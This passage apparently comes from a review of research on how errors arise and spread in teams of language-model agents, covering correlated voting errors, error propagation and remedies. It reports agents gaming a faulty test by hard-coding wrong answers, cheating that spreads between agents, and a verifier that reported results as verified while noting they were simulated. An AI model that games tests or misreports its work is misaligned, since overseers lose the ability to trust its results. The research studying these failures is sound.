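If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a three-vote lead before each move gives a 34% chance of completing a million moves without an error. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that chance to 99%.

Voting makes errors more likely on any step that the model gets wrong more often than right. If the model is right 40% of the time, the right answer is the first to gain a four-vote lead only about one time in six. The puzzle suits the method because even fairly weak models usually get its steps right, and because those steps are small and defined in advance, which isn't true of many real tasks.

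### Nine judges, two votes

Different models often give the same wrong answers, which limits how much independence is gained by asking several models instead of asking one repeatedly. Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

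Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. For a team that votes, the reason makes no difference.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such correlation does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

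k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. This is the variance formula for the 100 network programs, rearranged. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to do so less than once.

The panel was right 72% of the time, no better than its best member. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Items that people also found hard explained only 7% of that gap. On two other sets of items, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

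*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates the accuracy of a majority vote as Φ((p − ½)/√(p(1 − p)/N)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, p is the accuracy of each agent and N is the effective number of votes. Kohli's judges had an average accuracy of 67.5%. With N = 2.2, the formula gives 71%, which is close to the panel's actual score. The match is partly luck, because the formula assumes two possible answers and the judges chose among three.

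Requiring everyone to agree doesn't solve the problem. If five reviewers each approve a bad proposal 10% of the time and err independently, all five approve it once in 100,000 cases. If half of each reviewer's mistakes come from a weakness they all share, all five approve it in about 5% of cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that a unanimous yes can even be weaker evidence of quality if errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

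Models that check answers have the same weakness as models that vote on them. When Elliot Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

### How much do teams amplify errors?

Yubin Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, team type and task set, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. Their best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and centrally coordinated agents by a factor of 4.4.

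Those factors, estimated from records of the agents' work, are measures of how much extra work coordination failures create. They don't mean that teams fail 17 times as often. The last column below compares task failure rates.

| Arrangement | Extra-work factor | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
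| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The paper gives the ratio in the last column as about 1.1 to 1.3, but its average completion rates imply the values shown. Once Yubin Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, the extra-work factor had no significant effect on performance.

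The independent teams also had an unusual handicap, because the program that collected their answers joined them together without comparing them or taking a vote. Their poor result shows the harm in splitting a budget among agents whose work nobody checks, but it is little evidence for or against voting.

### Following an error through a team

Whether an error persists depends on how each agent responds to it and on who reads whose messages. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a team would respond to an error from measurements of its members. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an inserted error, and scored how much every agent's input and output changed. From these scores they estimated how strongly each agent reacts to errors in what it reads, then combined the estimates along the paths that messages take.

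The calculation resembles the one for the booksellers' price rules. If each agent passes on half of any error it receives, a chain of three agents passes on an eighth of the original error. But if three such agents all receive the same error and a fourth adds up their outputs, the fourth ends up with one and a half times the original error.

The predictions ranked the set-ups well, with a correlation of 0.84 between predicted and measured responses, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that predicted the final output directly from the inserted error. The method was only slightly better than that model at predicting the size of the responses, so it is more useful for finding the most sensitive set-up than for forecasting the damage.

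Yu and colleagues also measured the effect on accuracy. Averaged over six ways of organising a team, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in material that all the agents read. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error.

A false claim that starts with one agent can still reach all of them. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this like an infection. In each round, an agent adopts the claim with probability β from each teammate that it reads and that already holds the claim. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold it, the claim spreads if

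βρ > δ,

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, equals d if every agent reads d others. Unlike in the consensus games, one teammate can be enough to change an agent's mind.

For teams without a coordinator, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. If each agent reads four others, β would have to fall to about 0.006 for the claim to die out. The condition doesn't cover a one-way chain, where ρ is zero. A claim can't multiply there, but it can still pass to every later agent.

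In one experiment, the first agent's instructions contained a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of six widely used team frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even where some agents were assigned to review the work. The spread also depended on where an error started. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached 100% of agents, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 10% in one framework and 16% in the other.

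This is weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes than it may seem, because agents are supposed to trust their instructions. When Xie and colleagues put a plainly worded false claim in an ordinary message instead, it usually did not reach the final result.

### Evidence that nobody used

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied errors that teams made on their own rather than errors planted by researchers. They traced these errors from origin to final failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the larger of their two collections of runs, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its symptom appeared much later. The most common origins were a bad decision made with adequate information (42%) and a made-up fact or result (26%).

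In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 41 of those, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Teams responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the team changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

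These figures cover only failed runs. If a team noticed an error and fixed it, the run probably succeeded and was left out of the sample, so the study can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. A language model did all the annotation, and no human checked its records. In 59% of the runs where human labellers had marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the error's origin within one step of it, though an error's origin and the decisive mistake can be different steps.

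Some failures had causes outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those runs the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25.

### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a different kind of error, in which agents pursue a passing grade instead of what the task's owner wants. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code tailored to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

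Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of everyone's code. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But one cheater doesn't always lead others to cheat. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule.

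The results also differed between models. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied a cheat. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models copy more may depend on the set-up.

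### A small error or a learned norm?

Vaid favors the explanation that agents take the "accepted" label as permission. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Permission can encourage cheating even without a teammate. Among lone agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this.

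The record also shows agents how to pass, since every honest solution fails and the cheat works. This would explain why agents copied cheats that nobody had approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. The experiments suggest that both explanations matter.

If the agents had learned a norm, little of it carried over to a new agent. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

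This is amplification in the number of errors, because one cheat leads to many, much as one slip between tit-for-tat players affects hundreds of rounds. But each copied cheat clearly breaks an explicit rule, so it isn't a small mistake. If an agent's real aim is to have its code accepted, copying an accepted cheat is a best response and involves no regret. In that case, the harm comes from an error in the agent's objective, which rarely affects behaviour until the agent sees that cheating works. Making agents more accurate wouldn't prevent this, and testing each agent alone would have suggested a problem in only 7% of cases.

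### When teams beat their best member

Teams can also correct errors and solve problems that no member can solve alone. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) describes teams that learn from earlier collaborations how to divide roles and share information. On five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the teams averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for their strongest member. Giving that member as much computing as the whole team raised its score to 58.7%, so about 10 points of the team's 18-point advantage came from extra computing and the other 8 from working together.

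The teams also beat the 59.0% that a hypothetical selector would have scored by picking a correct answer whenever any member found one alone. Voting on the members' individual answers can't exceed that score, so the discussion must have produced correct answers that no member had reached independently.

Across eight sets of problems, teams gained most where members could recognise correct reasoning once someone produced it (rank correlation 0.90). This fits the results on voting, because an agent that can verify a solution doesn't have to rely on how many others agree with it.

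Whether a team outperforms a single agent also depends on the task. In Yubin Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams with a central coordinator averaged 63% on financial analysis, compared with 35% for a single agent. One agent could study company filings while another read the news, and the coordinator combined their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which scored 57%, and teams of independent agents scored only 17%. A single agent could make an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. Teams split these steps into separate jobs and used much of their fixed budget sending messages. Much of that loss would remain even if no agent made a mistake, so it is closer to ordinary inefficiency than to amplification of errors.

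Teams also tended to do no better than a single agent once that agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks alone. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models exceed that rate on more tasks.

### Comparing remedies

The effects below come from different tasks and measures, so they don't form a ranking.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting judges by reliability instead of counting votes equally | Closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting | Kohli |
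| Having a coordinator or teammates check results | 22.7% fewer factual errors | Yubin Kim and colleagues |
| Checking each claim in a message against a record of confirmed claims | Kept a planted falsehood out of the final result in at least 89% of runs | Xie and colleagues |
| Restoring the instructions of one agent, chosen by tracing the error | Accuracy rose from 17% to 31%, against 32% with no agent disabled | Yu and colleagues |
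| Giving retrieved documents to one chosen agent | Accuracy rose by 19 points, for 16% more text processed | Yu and colleagues |
| An honest agent's warning about an unlabelled cheat | Cheating fell from 64% to 21% | Vaid |
| A similar warning after the system had accepted the cheat | 82% still cheated | Vaid |

The teams with 22.7% fewer factual errors completed only about as many tasks as single agents did. The retrieval test had no inserted errors, so it shows that extra information helps but not that it repairs mistakes.

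The results with warnings show how much timing matters. In another experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that cheats are never recorded as accepted, but didn't test this.

Wang and colleagues judged that returning the team to an earlier state, a common remedy in computing, would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures they studied. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored team would have repeated it. They thought an independent judge reading the evidence the team had neglected could have caught 74% of the failures. Nobody has rerun those tasks with such a judge, and a language model in that role might miss the same errors as the agents it was checking.
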